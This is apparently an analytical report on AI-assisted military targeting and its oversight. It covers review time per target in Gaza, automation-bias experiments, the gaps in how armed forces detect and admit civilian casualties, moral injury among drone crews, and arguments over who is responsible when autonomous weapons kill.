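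The family of Shaldan al-Najjar, a commander in Palestinian Islamic Jihad, experienced both sets of rules. In 2014, the Israeli military phoned his neighbours and dropped a small warning projectile on his house before destroying it. Everyone escaped, including al-Najjar. On 10 October 2023, the military gave no warning before bombing a house he was visiting, killing him and 20 relatives, including a two-month-old baby.

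The military acknowledged to the Times that its rules of engagement had changed. It cited the scale of the attack, Hamas's tunnels and its practice of hiding among civilians, and maintained that its methods were lawful. A senior officer said the leadership had believed Israel's existence was at stake. Fear, grief and the new aim of destroying Hamas all favored looser rules, so nobody can say how much each contributed. But the military began permitting more harm to Palestinian civilians within hours of the killing of Israelis. Harm to a force's own side can thus lead it to abandon restraints it learned in earlier wars.

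This also complicates Arkin's argument that machines would fight better because they feel no anger. B. trusted a statistical system more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days before, and said that "the machine did it coldly". But people who had also just lost friends and relatives were choosing the threshold and the civilian limits. Software applied their choices without anger to thousands of cases, and nobody was required to reconsider each one.

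### How many minutes for each target?

Political leaders wanted more targets than the army had. *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (Ben Daniel, 2026) reports that about 48 hours into the war, the chief of staff told the cabinet that the air force had struck 1,500 targets, and that Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why it was not 5,000. By 10 November, 35 days into the war, the army said that it had attacked 15,000 targets, or about 429 a day.

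The number of people who approved them is not public. RUSI describes a targeting directorate of hundreds of soldiers and analysts, but many of them would have had other jobs. Suppose that 20 people reviewed targets for eight hours (480 minutes) a day:

20 × 480 ÷ 429 ≈ 22 minutes for each target

If two people have to examine each target separately, as the IDF's rules appear to require, each has 11 minutes per target. The reviewers must also read the proposals they reject. The interview with Woodcock and Rehak cites around 1,000 potential targets a day, which would leave less than 10 minutes per target for one reviewer, or less than five for each of two.

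Some checks cannot be done in 20 seconds. For example, officers sometimes tried to trace the phones of a building's other pre-war residents, which could take more than an hour. Spending an hour on each of a day's 429 targets would require 54 people working eight-hour shifts, whereas one officer spending 20 seconds on each could approve them all in under two and a half hours.

The calculation treats every target alike, although analysts had vetted some of the 15,000 before the war. Checking 60 targets for 20 seconds each takes an officer 20 minutes a day, which suggests that a lack of time does not fully explain why the checks were so short. B. probably had other duties, but another of Abraham's sources said that junior militants were not worth the manpower and time. If that was why the checks were short, more reviewers would not have helped unless commanders also wanted more careful checks.

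### Experiments with machine advice

More time does not guarantee independent judgement either. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice without checking it enough, as the Patriot operator did in 2003. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) tested how readily people give up their own judgement in a simulated drone war.

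Participants saw eight grey images for 650 milliseconds each, every one marked with a symbol for enemies or for civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants said from memory which symbol it had carried. A robot gave its opinion, then participants answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. The robot had told them it could make mistakes. Its opinions were random, and it disagreed with the participant in half of the 12 rounds. Participants did not learn during the task whether their answers were right.

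| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135, at a university | 423, online |
| Changed their answer when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Accuracy of first answers | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Accuracy after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

In the second experiment, people who heard a dissenting robot did worse than chance. A humanlike appearance made little difference, since people changed 65.1 per cent of answers even when a plain machine showed its opinion in a text box. They were somewhat less likely to change their answer when they had first seen civilians, so they were not indifferent to the simulated deaths.

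The task tested memory of a flashed symbol, and the participants were not trained analysts with a file to consult. Real software may also be more accurate than its users, in which case following it would reduce errors. But a reviewer who always follows the software adds nothing to its accuracy. Schmitt expects experienced commanders, whom Holbrook and colleagues did not test, to be more sceptical because they trust their own instincts and dislike losing control.

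A later study, *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), did use military participants, though young ones. For three months, 62 US cadets worked with either a robot or a human adviser on tasks such as validating targets. They then faced an imaginary war and chose, on a five-point scale, how far to sacrifice soldiers to save civilians or the reverse. After the adviser recommended the option with the fewest total deaths, which sacrificed all the civilians, 30 of the 62 changed their answer. The rate was nearly the same with the robot (49 per cent) as with the human (48 per cent). When the same adviser then argued for protecting civilians, 28 of the 30 changed their answer again.

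The dilemma had no correct answer, so the study measured whether advice influenced the cadets, not whether it led them into error. It also had no control group that answered twice without advice, and some cadets might have changed their minds anyway. Still, the similar results for robot and human advisers suggest that part of what looks like automation bias is ordinary deference to a colleague. A second officer who knows that the first has approved a target may defer in the same way.

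### Making approval count

A force can require a second source before anyone approves a target, but that source has to be independent of the first. A phone's location and a call from the same phone will both mislead if the owner has given the phone away. Hearing the person discuss their role in an armed group is better evidence, but it takes time and Arabic-speaking listeners, and some real fighters will escape because they never mention their role. Suppose that the software is wrong about 10 targets in 100. If an independent source exposes eight of those errors, two remain, while a source that depends on the same phone might expose none.

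A minimum review time limits how many targets a force can approve, and planners can calculate that limit. If each target needs 30 minutes, the 20 reviewers in the example can handle 320 a day, so the force must either give up 109 of the 429 targets or find seven more reviewers. Urgent targets would need an exemption, and commanders who are short of targets will be tempted to label more of them urgent. A reviewer can also open the file and let the 30 minutes pass without examining it.

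Tracking how often reviewers reject proposals takes little effort and can show that they are missing errors. If 10 per cent of the software's proposals are wrong and reviewers reject 1 per cent of proposals, they are catching at most one error in ten. A quota for rejections would be a mistake, because reviewers could meet it by rejecting easy cases. Supervisors could instead insert proposals that they know to be wrong and count how many reviewers approve. That takes staff time and a reliable way to withdraw the false targets before anyone attacks them.

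Reviewers who record their own view before seeing the software's rating may still defer to it. In Holbrook and colleagues' experiments, participants gave their own answer first and still changed it in most cases where the robot disagreed. Recording the first answer is useful mainly because it lets a supervisor see how often reviewers change their minds to match the software. Tossell and colleagues recommend presenting competing considerations together, which for a target would mean showing the best evidence that the person is a civilian beside the evidence that they are not. Someone has to look for the evidence that the person is a civilian, since software trained to find militants may not supply it.

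An inspector can look for signs that approval has become a formality, but most of them can have an innocent explanation.

| Sign | Innocent explanation to rule out |
|---|---|
| Reviewers approve targets faster than they could read the evidence | A colleague had already examined each case and recorded the reasons |
| They reject far fewer proposals than the software gets wrong | Analysts had removed the bad proposals earlier |
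| The threshold falls, or the list grows, when attacks slow down | New intelligence arrived at the same time |
| Approvers can give no reason except the rating | The form did not ask for one, but the reviewer can still explain the case |
| Every strike on a junior fighter has the same civilian limit | Commanders still weigh each case and refuse some below the limit |

The third sign was especially clear in Gaza. One of Abraham's sources, acting on their own initiative, added about 1,200 people to the home-tracking system because the number of attacks had fallen.

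An inspector can test the explanations by having a separate team judge a random sample of approved files without seeing the rating or the first reviewer's verdict. But Ben Daniel argues that thousands of strikes, each defensible on paper, can add up to killing on an enormous scale that no single approval reveals. The short-lived cap of 500 civilians a day addressed the total, though Schmitt warned that officers might read it as a quota. An inspector can track the total without a cap by adding up the civilian deaths that approvers accepted in advance each week.

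## Finding out who was harmed

Adding up the civilian deaths that approvers accepted in advance gives an inspector only a forecast. To learn what the attacks did, somebody has to find the victims and connect them with a particular strike. *U.S. Department of Defense Civilian Casualty Policies and Procedures* (McNerney, Tarini and colleagues, 2022), a study that Congress required from the research organisation RAND, shows that US military personnel, such as pilots and image analysts, tend to notice different victims from those outsiders report.

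### What each source can see

Video from aircraft is usually the quickest check, but it can miss people. Sewall and Lewis's *Joint Civilian Casualty Study* (2010), a review of the harm that US forces caused in Afghanistan, found that staff there could find and declassify footage within two hours of an aircraft landing. Khan's *Hidden Pentagon Records Reveal Patterns of Failure in Deadly Airstrikes* (2021) analysed 1,311 confidential US assessments from the air war against Islamic State (ISIS) in Iraq and Syria, and found that the footage often missed people inside buildings, under trees, or under the covers that shade cars and market stalls. Analysts saw "no civilian presence" where families were sleeping indoors through the days of the Ramadan fast.

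Troops who visit the site can photograph the damage, collect physical evidence and talk to survivors. Sewall and Lewis rate this the best way to establish what happened, especially if the troops bring local soldiers, who sometimes notice evidence that foreigners miss. The visits were dangerous in Afghanistan, where the Taliban learned to prepare ambushes after major fights. Teams also had to arrive quickly to count bodies, because Afghan families bury their dead soon after death and custom prohibits exhuming them.

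When nobody could visit the site, units relied on Afghans to bring casualties to the base gate. This missed people who lived far away, did not know they could ask for compensation, or feared Taliban reprisals. Complaints can also overstate the harm. After strikes at Azizabad in 2008 and Farah in 2009, local people appear to have inflated the number of dead to claim more money.

Hospital records list names, dates and injuries, and Khan used them, along with death certificates, to verify casualties. But people who die immediately may never reach a hospital, and a doctor can seldom tell whose bomb caused a wound.

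Some journalists and monitoring groups interview witnesses in person, as Human Rights Watch and the UN mission in Afghanistan did. Others, such as the British organisation Airwars, mainly collect reports from local news and social media. None of them can see the military's strike records unless the military releases them, so they may blame the wrong air force. But they can reopen a case that the military considers closed, as the New York Times did after the Kabul drone strike of August 2021.

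| Source | Speed | Cost to the force | Finds best | Tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video from the air | Hours | Low if an aircraft is already there, high if it has to leave another mission | People hit in the open or in vehicles | People inside buildings |
| Troops at the site | Hours to days | High, including the risk of ambush | Bodies in rubble, survivors, causes | Places too dangerous or remote to visit |
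| Complaints from local people | Days to months | Low, mostly staff and interpreters | Victims near a base | Distant or frightened families |
| Hospital records | Days to weeks | Low, if the hospital cooperates | The wounded, with names and dates | People who died at once |
| Journalists and monitors | Hours to years | Low, mostly staff time to answer them | Large incidents in towns | Isolated deaths, and which force attacked |

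### How much aerial checks miss

Larry Lewis, the lead analyst on the *Joint Civilian Casualty Study*, compared assessments from air video with ground investigations in Afghanistan. In 21 cases from 2010, the ground investigations had found civilian casualties. McNerney and colleagues, who include Lewis, report that the earlier video assessments had missed them in 19 of the 21 cases, or about 90 per cent.

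People often repeat this figure without explaining the sample. In every case, ground investigators had found casualties, so the figure measures how often video missed known harm. It does not mean that 90 per cent of strikes with clean footage killed civilians. If commanders mostly sent investigators where local people disputed the video, the sample also contains too many of the cases that video handles badly. With only 21 cases, the true share could plausibly lie anywhere between 70 and 99 per cent, even if the sample had been random. Even 70 per cent would be high enough to rule out relying on video alone.

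On 17 March 2017, a US aircraft dropped one guided bomb on two ISIS snipers on the second storey of a building in west Mosul. The bomb set off explosives that ISIS had stored inside, and the building collapsed. US and Iraqi forces had watched the building closely without realising that civilians were sheltering there. The Intercept's *U.S. Military Rarely Visits Bomb Sites or Talks to Survivors* reports that it took a site visit to find the bodies on the lower floors and conversations with relatives to identify them. Investigators inspected the site twice, but counts of the civilians killed still differ. McNerney and colleagues give 101, while The Intercept gives 137 to 140.

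In 2018 the US Joint Staff reviewed 191 incidents in the war against ISIS in which the military accepted that it had harmed civilians. The review found that military sources had helped identify all but 23 of the incidents, but that outside reports accounted for 58 per cent of the casualties that the military identified from 2015 to 2017. McNerney and colleagues explain that the military is good at noticing civilian harm in small incidents in the open or involving vehicles, and worse at noticing it in strikes on buildings, which usually kill more people. If both figures describe the same incidents, the 23 that only outsiders found had on average about ten times as many casualties as the rest.

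This distorts what the military learns as well as how many deaths it counts. Khan found that in more than half of the cases the US military accepted, one or two civilians had died after entering the target area while the weapon was already on its way. A camera pointed at the target records such deaths. A commander who studied only the accepted cases might conclude that passers-by were the main problem and order wider camera views. Wider views would save some people, but they wouldn't reveal a family in a basement.

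### Counts from outside the military

The journalists Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal tried to measure how often strikes killed civilians, including strikes nobody had complained about. They visited the sites of nearly 150 coalition air strikes in northern Iraq and reported in 2017 that one in five had killed civilians. According to The Intercept, that was more than 31 times the rate the US-led coalition acknowledged, which implies an official rate of roughly one strike in 155.

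The great strength of their method was that it started from strikes rather than allegations, so it could reveal deaths that nobody had reported. Its main weakness is that they worked in places ISIS had recently lost, including towns and a district of Mosul, where a bomb was more likely to hit civilians than in open desert. One in five is therefore a fair estimate for those places but probably too high for the whole campaign. Still, strikes elsewhere would have had to kill civilians extremely rarely to bring the average down to one in 155.

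Khan's later work had a different bias. The Pentagon had released the 1,311 assessments, out of at least 2,866, after information requests and lawsuits. Khan then visited 60 sites where the military had accepted that it had harmed civilians, and about three dozen where it had rejected the allegation or not yet assessed it. Such visits can show that the military wrongly dismissed cases and undercounted the dead, but not how often strikes in general went wrong.

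Airwars tries to list every reported death instead of taking a sample. Wilmot's *Benefit of the Doubt* reports that the coalition admits killing at least 1,437 civilians, while Airwars puts the toll between 8,000 and 13,000. Airwars will miss deaths that nobody posted online or printed. It may also count some people twice, or blame the coalition for a bomb that another force dropped. Its range is wide because of these uncertainties, but even its lower figure is more than five times the coalition's.

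| What the two sides counted | Military's figure | Outside figure | Outside figure as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of strikes in Iraq that killed civilians (Khan and Gopal) | About 1 in 155 | 1 in 5 | 31 |
| Civilians killed in the war against ISIS (Airwars) | 1,437 | 8,000–13,000 | 6–9 |
| Civilians killed in Syria in 2019 (Airwars) | 21 | 490–1,118 | 23–53 |
| Civilians killed in Afghanistan in 2019 (UN) | 108 | 559 | 5 |

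McNerney and colleagues compiled the two comparisons for 2019. The gap was much smaller in Afghanistan, where UN staff could interview witnesses and foreign troops were still in the country, than in Syria, where neither side had much access. Part of the gap in Syria arose because Airwars counted deaths from the whole coalition's operations, while the figure of 21 covered only US operations.

### Why investigations find nothing

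Assessors first check an allegation against the strike log, and they usually reject it as "noncredible" if the log shows no strike at that place and time. But the log may be wrong. RAND's study of the battle for Raqqa, a Syrian city that ISIS held until 2017, found that staff sometimes typed entries by hand and made mistakes. One US operator told the researchers that "data is missing, but I can't tell you how much".

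Finding the supporting evidence was often harder. Some staff assessing civilian casualties could not open the classified network that held the official damage assessments. After the military replaced the software that stored strike videos, one official had to fly to another country to collect a copy of the old database. Video was scarcest for strikes in self-defence, which crews carried out without the file that accompanies a planned target. Many allegations also arrived long after the strike, and staff rotated out in the meantime.

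With enough effort, a force can overcome such problems. After an intense series of strikes in Iraq, a team of ten worked full time to put three days of coalition strikes in order, so that they would "play out like a movie". The team needed to know whether a coalition bomb had hit a particular building. Until then, even the people who had directed the strikes had no complete picture. McNerney and colleagues found no other reconstruction as thorough.

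Assessors seldom made up for weak records by asking people who were there. Khan found that officials had interviewed survivors or witnesses in only two of the 1,311 assessments. Assessors often rejected reports because the video showed no bodies, although the footage was too short to rule out civilian deaths. They accepted 216 cases as credible and recommended a full investigation in fewer than 12 per cent of those.

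Full investigations were only slightly better. Researchers from the Center for Civilians in Conflict and Columbia Law School examined 228 US investigations from Afghanistan, Iraq and Syria between 2002 and 2015. Investigators had visited the site in 16 per cent of them and interviewed civilian witnesses in 21.5 per cent, The Intercept reports. The military had thought these cases worth investigating, so the figures probably make its overall practice look better than it was. Investigators could not safely visit towns that ISIS still held, which explains some of the missing visits, but not the failure to telephone survivors or to visit after a town had changed hands.

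In many of Khan's cases, the command that had approved a strike was also responsible for examining it. Officers who believed before an attack that a house held only fighters will tend to read the footage the same way afterwards, so their assessment can be wrong even if nobody lies. In July 2016, US special forces bombed what they took for ISIS staging areas near Tokhar in northern Syria and reported killing 85 fighters. They had hit houses where farming families were sheltering for the night, and more than 120 villagers died.

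In Afghanistan, reporting forms normally listed zero civilians killed and wounded until someone had checked on the ground, so a reader could not tell whether someone had checked and found no casualties or nobody had checked. Sewall and Lewis proposed entering "unknown" instead, which would take almost no effort. A commander could then count the unknowns to see how many strikes nobody had examined.

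### Four years to admit a strike

A government can know about harm long before it tells the public. On the night of 2 June 2015, Dutch F-16s bombed an ISIS bomb factory in Hawija, northern Iraq. The explosives inside went off, wrecking the surrounding neighbourhood and killing about 70 civilians. Later that month, the Dutch defence minister told parliament that she knew of no civilian casualties from Dutch strikes. In October 2019, the broadcaster NOS and the newspaper NRC revealed that Dutch aircraft had carried out the attack. The government confirmed this in November, four years and five months after the bombing. An independent commission under Winnie Sorgdrager, a former justice minister, reported in January 2025.

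People in Hawija knew about the explosion immediately, but the Netherlands took four years to admit that it was responsible. Governments in a coalition can easily avoid such admissions when they do not publish their own strikes. Until the admission, survivors did not know which government to ask for help, and Dutch members of parliament could not press for changes to the campaign because they did not know its results. By then, Dutch jets had stopped flying over Iraq, so any lessons could help only in a later war.

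### What happens without a register

Britain says it has killed one civilian in ten years of bombing ISIS. In March 2018, a British aircraft attacked three militants in eastern Syria, and a civilian on a motorbike "crossed into the strike area at the last moment", according to the defence minister's statement to parliament, quoted in Middle East Eye's *British war monitor challenges UK refusal to provide details of civilian death*. Aerial video is good at catching this kind of death. Syrian human rights groups had not recorded any such death there, according to Briefly's *Secrecy around UK military civilian harm risks undermining public confidence*. But the death was also missing from the coalition's own casualty records, so anyone relying on those would have concluded that Britain had killed nobody.

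The UK Ministry of Defence's *UK MOD Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response (CHMR) Baseline Study 2024/25* (2026), a summary of an independent review, acknowledges that the ministry keeps no central register of civilian harm or of allegations. Specialists compare each allegation with strike records and dismiss most of them, because the evidence is thin or because British forces were not operating in the area. Many of those dismissals may be correct, but nobody systematically records the allegation, the reason for rejecting it or any lesson from it. If a witness comes forward two years later, there may be no file to reopen, and nobody is likely to notice if five weak allegations all involve the same type of building.

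Many officials interviewed for the review believed the absence of credible allegations showed that British precautions worked. This reasoning is circular, since the ministry decides which allegations are credible and has no set procedure for investigating them. According to the summary, confidence in prevention reduced the incentive to build anything to detect failures. The casualty-tracking systems from the land campaigns in Iraq and Afghanistan fell into disuse.

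British precautions may well be better than average. The review describes cautious damage estimates, long surveillance and compulsory legal advice. But Wilmot, writing in the London Review of Books, finds no reason to think British strikes are that much more precise than American ones, and suggests that Britain may demand stronger proof before it reviews a case. Action on Armed Violence, a British charity, believes that nine Royal Air Force strikes between 2016 and 2018 probably killed at least 29 civilians. The ministry replied that there was "no evidence" of any deaths, according to Forces News' *No evidence to support charity's claim*. That reply would be more convincing if the ministry kept a register and published its method for examining claims.

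Airwars went to a tribunal to learn how the ministry had assessed the one civilian death it had admitted. The ministry won, but the tribunal warned that having no published procedure at all could undermine public confidence, according to Airwars' *Secrecy around UK military civilian harm ‘risks undermining public confidence’*. The review recommends tracking allegations, setting rules for investigations and making more use of public information such as social media. In April 2026, officials were still preparing advice for ministers. A register of allegations is the cheapest of these measures, and the others depend on it because investigators have to know which cases exist.

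### When nobody is watching

Air campaigns already lack the ground troops who found much of the civilian harm in Afghanistan, but somebody usually still watches the target on a screen. Towards the end of an attack in East Mosul in January 2017, the person watching typed "looks like children as well" into the chat log. The building had held three families, and eight civilians died. An autonomous weapon attacking far from any troops might have nobody watching who could report such harm. Reports from outside the military would then be almost the only source, and they are weakest for isolated deaths in remote places. In *Autonomous military targeting* (November 2026), Iain Overton of Action on Armed Violence links Britain's plans for such weapons to its defence ministry's failure to record civilian harm.

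A weapon could keep better records of its strikes than people do by automatically saving the time, the position, the last images and the reason its software classified something as a target. That would remove the typing errors and missing entries that let assessors reject true allegations. Searching these records might show in seconds whether a weapon had struck a certain street, which took the team of ten so much work to establish in Iraq.

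It would do much less to reveal who died. A munition that destroys itself on impact films its approach but not the aftermath, and its camera, like a drone's, cannot see through a roof. If the software misidentified farmers as fighters, its log will record them as fighters, much like the report from Tokhar. A weapon without a working data link, such as the drone in Zaporizhzhia, may send nothing back. A second drone could stay to film the site, but it would add cost, might be shot down, and would still miss bodies under rubble.

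The check therefore has to come from something other than the sensors and software that chose the target. The NATO-led force in Afghanistan required higher-level approval for any operation planned without a damage assessment. Some units held their mortar fire when they did not expect to be able to check the result. A force could apply the same rule to autonomous weapons and refuse to activate one without a plan for who will check the result, and how. That would rule out some attacks deep in enemy territory, a real military disadvantage, so commanders would press for exceptions.

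A force can also estimate how much harm it misses by inspecting strikes that nobody has complained about, as Khan and Gopal did. Suppose that it has made 1,000 strikes and recorded civilian harm in 10 (these numbers are invented). An independent team visits 50 sites chosen at random and finds harm at five. The best estimate is then 100 harmful strikes, ten times as many as the force recorded. Because the sample is small, the true number could be anywhere from about 33 to 218, but even 33 is more than three times the recorded figure. If the enemy still holds the ground, the team can start with satellite images and telephone interviews and visit later. Sites that stay out of reach should remain in the results as "unknown", because leaving them out would make the force look better wherever its strikes are hardest to check.

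## Feeling and answering for the harm

When a force learns that it has killed civilians, the people involved may feel guilt or grief, and others may blame them. Either could make later attacks more careful. A pilot who has killed a child may look longer before firing again, and a commander who has faced a public inquiry may tighten the rules. But the pilot may instead sleep badly and leave the air force, and the commander may only learn to say less in public. Researchers have measured the distress of those involved much more often than any effect on later attacks.

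### What killing does to drone crews

Moral injury is lasting distress from having done, allowed or witnessed something one judges to be wrong. Ordinary combat trauma comes mostly from fear for one's own life, but drone crews can suffer moral injury without being in danger. For that reason, according to *Application of unmanned aerial vehicles in modern battlefields*, a medical review from August 2026, many of them do not meet a strict definition of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD).

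*The War You Never Leave* (2025) describes how crews stay on target after a strike and watch people carry away the wounded and gather bodies into blankets. The Intercept (2021) reports that when the author Wayne Phelps asked crews about their worst day at work, many described such scenes. One sensor operator had watched a son pick up the pieces of his father, whom the crew had just killed.

*Combat and operational risk factors for post-traumatic stress disorder symptom criteria* (Chappelle, Goodman and colleagues, 2019) studied 715 members of US Air Force drone crews who had witnessed at least one traumatic event as it happened. About 44 of them (6.15 per cent) met the symptom criteria for PTSD. Those who had seen more events in which bystanders died were more likely to have the symptoms. Long working hours and being between 31 and 40 years old also raised the odds. *By the Numbers* (Center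 for Deployment Psychology, 2019) reports that a sense of shared responsibility for a bystander's death raised them too.

Everyone in the sample had witnessed something traumatic, so the rate does not describe drone crews in general. An earlier survey of 1,084 operators found a rate of 4.3 per cent, compared with 10 to 18 per cent among troops returning from deployment. Forty-four cases are too few to separate the effects of age, working hours and bystander deaths with much confidence. Distress could also explain the link with responsibility, since distressed people may blame themselves more.

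Chappelle and colleagues measured distress, not targeting. Their results cannot show whether crews who had seen bystanders die attacked differently afterwards.

*Association Between Responsibility for the Death of Others and Postdeployment Mental Health* followed US soldiers who had served in Afghanistan. Eight to nine months after their return, those who reported responsibility for a death had 42 per cent higher odds of PTSD and 55 per cent higher odds of suicidal thoughts or behaviour. Neither link was statistically significant at two to three months, so a commander who checks on a unit only in the first weeks could miss much of the distress.

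### Does feeling bad make people more careful?

Lieutenant Colonel Joseph Campo, who spent a year studying US drone crews, came closer to measuring conduct. About 74 per cent of the pilots in his study reported an emotional reaction to their first strike, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. C4ISRNET (2015) reported that Campo also found 22 cases in which pilots had permission to fire but held back because they thought the situation did not call for it or the collateral damage would be too great.

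Those 22 decisions may have saved lives. But attributing them to guilt would require knowing whether pilots who had already killed bystanders held back more often than pilots who had not, and how many times pilots with the same permission fired.

*Remoteness decreases negative feelings about killing* (Katz, McManus and colleagues, 2026) compared feelings and behaviour in an experiment with insects. Students were told that a machine crushed ladybirds, though it only made a noise, and were asked to kill at least two of the ten inside. Of the 205 students who believed the machine killed the insects, about half sat beside it and the rest operated it by video from another room. The remote group felt less bad about the killing, scoring 5.1 on a nine-point scale against 5.9 for the group beside the machine. The remote group also killed slightly more insects, but the difference could easily have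 been due to chance. Across both groups, students who felt worse killed fewer.

That supports the idea that bad feelings restrain people, but Katz and colleagues asked about feelings only after the killing. Some students may have disliked the task from the start, which would explain why they both stopped early and felt bad. The students could also stop without disobeying anyone, unlike a pilot with orders to attack.

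People who help carry out strikes from a distance can still feel for their targets. *The Distance Paradox*, a study of British Reaper drone crews, discusses how prolonged surveillance can make a target seem human again. One analyst whom Phelps describes had watched a man being "a normal dad every day for six months" and found it hard when the time came to strike him. The analyst's sympathy does not show that the man was the wrong target, so a force cannot treat every case of distress as evidence of a mistake.

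An air force could investigate the effect of guilt with its own records. It could match crews who had seen a bystander die with crews who had flown similar missions without such a death, and compare how many of its next 50 authorised attacks each crew broke off. It would also have to count the people who left, because if the most troubled crew members ask for other work, those who remain may look unaffected.

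The US Air Force Research Laboratory is looking for ways to prevent moral injury in order to improve crews' health and readiness (AFRL, 2026). Crews deserve that help, but a sensor operator who cannot stop thinking about one strike may also know why it went wrong. If the operator tells only a therapist, the people who choose targets won't learn from it.

### Giving orders to a person or a robot

Several people usually share the work of an attack, which can weaken each person's sense of having caused the result. In *Only giving orders*, Caspar, Cleeremans and Haggard (2018) had volunteers take turns as a commander, an agent who gave electric shocks and a victim who received them. They measured the sense of agency, the feeling of being the author of an action, through volunteers' estimates of the delay between an action and its result, which people tend to judge as shorter when they feel in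 control. Agents' sense of agency fell when they acted under coercive orders, but it had not simply passed to the commanders, whose own sense of agency also fell when they gave those orders.

*Commanding or Being a Simple Intermediary* (Caspar, Ioumpa and colleagues, 2022) added a robot. In two experiments, participants earned five cents for every mildly painful shock given to a victim in another room, and they saw the victim's hand twitch over a video link. As commanders, they chose in each of 60 rounds whether to order a shock, and either a person or a robot pressed the button. As intermediaries, they passed on the experimenter's orders to a person, and half of those orders were to give a shock.

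| Participant's role | Felt responsibility, experiment 1 | Felt responsibility, experiment 2 | Average shocks ordered, experiments 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commander of a robot | 82% | 86% | 24.1 and 22.6 |
| Commander of a person | 81% | 76% | 24.3 and 22.5 |
| Intermediary | 56% | 56% | 24.6 and 27.5 |

In the second experiment, commanders felt more responsible when a robot carried out the order, perhaps because they could not share the responsibility with it. They still ordered the same number of shocks. People can evidently feel more responsible without behaving better, at least when the victim is a stranger in mild pain.

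These results are evidence against the fear that commanders will feel blameless whenever a machine does the killing. But the robot only pressed the button that the commander had chosen, so it was more like a guided missile than an autonomous weapon. The experiments did not test how responsible a commander feels when the machine picks the victims and the commander may never see them.

The experiments showed that a human intermediary may refuse an order. In each one, ten participants refused to pass on some of the orders to give a shock, whereas a robot built like the one in the laboratory would have carried out every order.

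Advice from a machine can also make people feel less responsible. Salatino, Prevel and colleagues (2023), in *Fire! Do Not Fire!*, asked 31 Belgian military cadets to act as drone operators. In the difficult cases, an attack might kill nearby allied soldiers, while holding fire would let the enemy kill five. On a scale from −100 to 100, the cadets rated their responsibility at 84 with only basic visual help, 72 when the system displayed the risk and 59 when it recommended a decision. They attacked in about 54 per cent of the difficult cases, with no significant difference between levels of help. No civilians were at risk, and with so few cadets the experiment could have missed a modest effect.

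In a later experiment, reported in *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (2025), cadets worked with an aggressive AI system, a cautious one or none. The advice did influence their choices in the difficult cases, and they felt less responsible with either system than with none. Since even cautious advice made them feel less responsible, people who feel less responsible will not necessarily attack more.

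### The Kabul drone strike

On 29 August 2021, a US drone fired a missile at a car in Kabul. Three days earlier, a suicide bomber had killed 13 US troops at the city's airport, and the military believed the car's driver was preparing another attack for Islamic State. The military announced that it had removed an imminent threat, and General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, called the strike "righteous".

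On 10 September, the New York Times published an investigation of the last day of the driver, Zemari Ahmadi. He worked for an American aid organisation, and the containers he had loaded into the car probably held water. A week later, the military admitted that it had mistakenly killed ten civilians, seven of them children.

The Pentagon then investigated the strike and called it an "honest mistake". In December, Schifrin and Rogin of PBS NewsHour reported that the Pentagon would change its procedures but discipline nobody. Its spokesman, John Kirby, described "a breakdown in process and execution and procedure" but denied negligence or misconduct. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin had accepted the advice of the heads of Special Operations Command and Central Command, which was responsible for operations in Afghanistan. Both generals, whose own commands would have had to answer for any structural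 problem, denied that civilian casualties revealed one.

No one was punished, so punishment cannot explain the change in procedures, though fear of it may have contributed. Outsiders know too little about the crew's feelings to judge whether guilt mattered. The military defended the strike until reporters had identified the driver, then reversed its position a week later, so publicity was probably the decisive pressure behind the admission. But the military had begun looking into reports of civilian deaths straight after the strike, and might eventually have reached the same conclusion without that pressure.

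The reporters embarrassed the Pentagon and supplied facts it had lacked or ignored, such as where Ahmadi worked and why he was carrying containers. A force that collected such facts itself would depend less on public embarrassment to learn from its mistakes. It would also learn from strikes in places harder for reporters to reach than central Kabul. The wider reform of 2022 and 2023 had other causes too, including the reviews of strikes in Syria.

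Larry Lewis, whose studies of Afghanistan found that video assessments had missed many deaths, told Schifrin that the Kabul strike repeated a familiar pattern. Civilians had been just outside the camera's frame, and nobody had paused before firing to ask what had changed. Lewis had analysed thousands of strikes, and he said the military seemed to have "amnesia". He wanted senior leaders held accountable for the recurring faults, not only the people who pulled the trigger. He had seen special operations forces take great care at some times and much less at others, depending on whether their commanders insisted on it.

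Talbert and Wolfendale, in *Drone Warfare, Civilian Deaths, and the Narrative of Honest Mistakes*, reject the Pentagon's phrase "honest mistake". They argue that people can deserve blame for harm they did not foresee if they would have foreseen it had they cared enough to check. A drone strike involves many people, each of whom has only some of the information. If investigators ask only whether each person knew that civilians were present, everyone can truthfully answer no, and no one is held responsible. Talbert and Wolfendale therefore blame the institution as well as some individuals. They also cite the political scientist Neta Crawford, who found that the number of civilians US forces killed rose and fell as their rules and procedures changed, which means that many of the deaths were avoidable.

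Their argument is a strong reason to examine the institution, but it does not show how careless any one person in the Kabul strike was. An analyst who, under the threat of another bombing, mistook water for explosives may have cared a great deal. Investigators can leave that question open and still ask who designed a process in which nobody had to look for an innocent explanation.

### Whom people blame when a machine kills

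With an autonomous weapon, it may be harder to find anyone to blame. *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* (Kneer and Christen, 2024) explains the best-known version of this worry, from the philosopher Robert Sparrow. In his example, an autonomous aircraft deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender, for reasons of its own. Sparrow argues that holding the aircraft responsible would be pointless, because a machine cannot suffer and so nobody can punish it. He also argues that its programmers and commander did not control the decision, so blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their adult children do. That leaves a "responsibility gap", a wrong for which nobody can fairly answer.

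Critics reject the step about the commander because people who supervise others often have to answer for acts they did not choose. Sparrow's aircraft is also much more independent than a munition that follows a target description. If such a munition attacks a tractor because its software confuses tractors with missile launchers, investigators can ask who tested it and who sent it to farming country.

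The public does not seem to see a gap in responsibility. In a survey experiment published in 2015, the political scientist James Igoe Walsh found that people still held political and military leaders responsible when an autonomous weapon was involved, and also blamed those who designed and programmed it.

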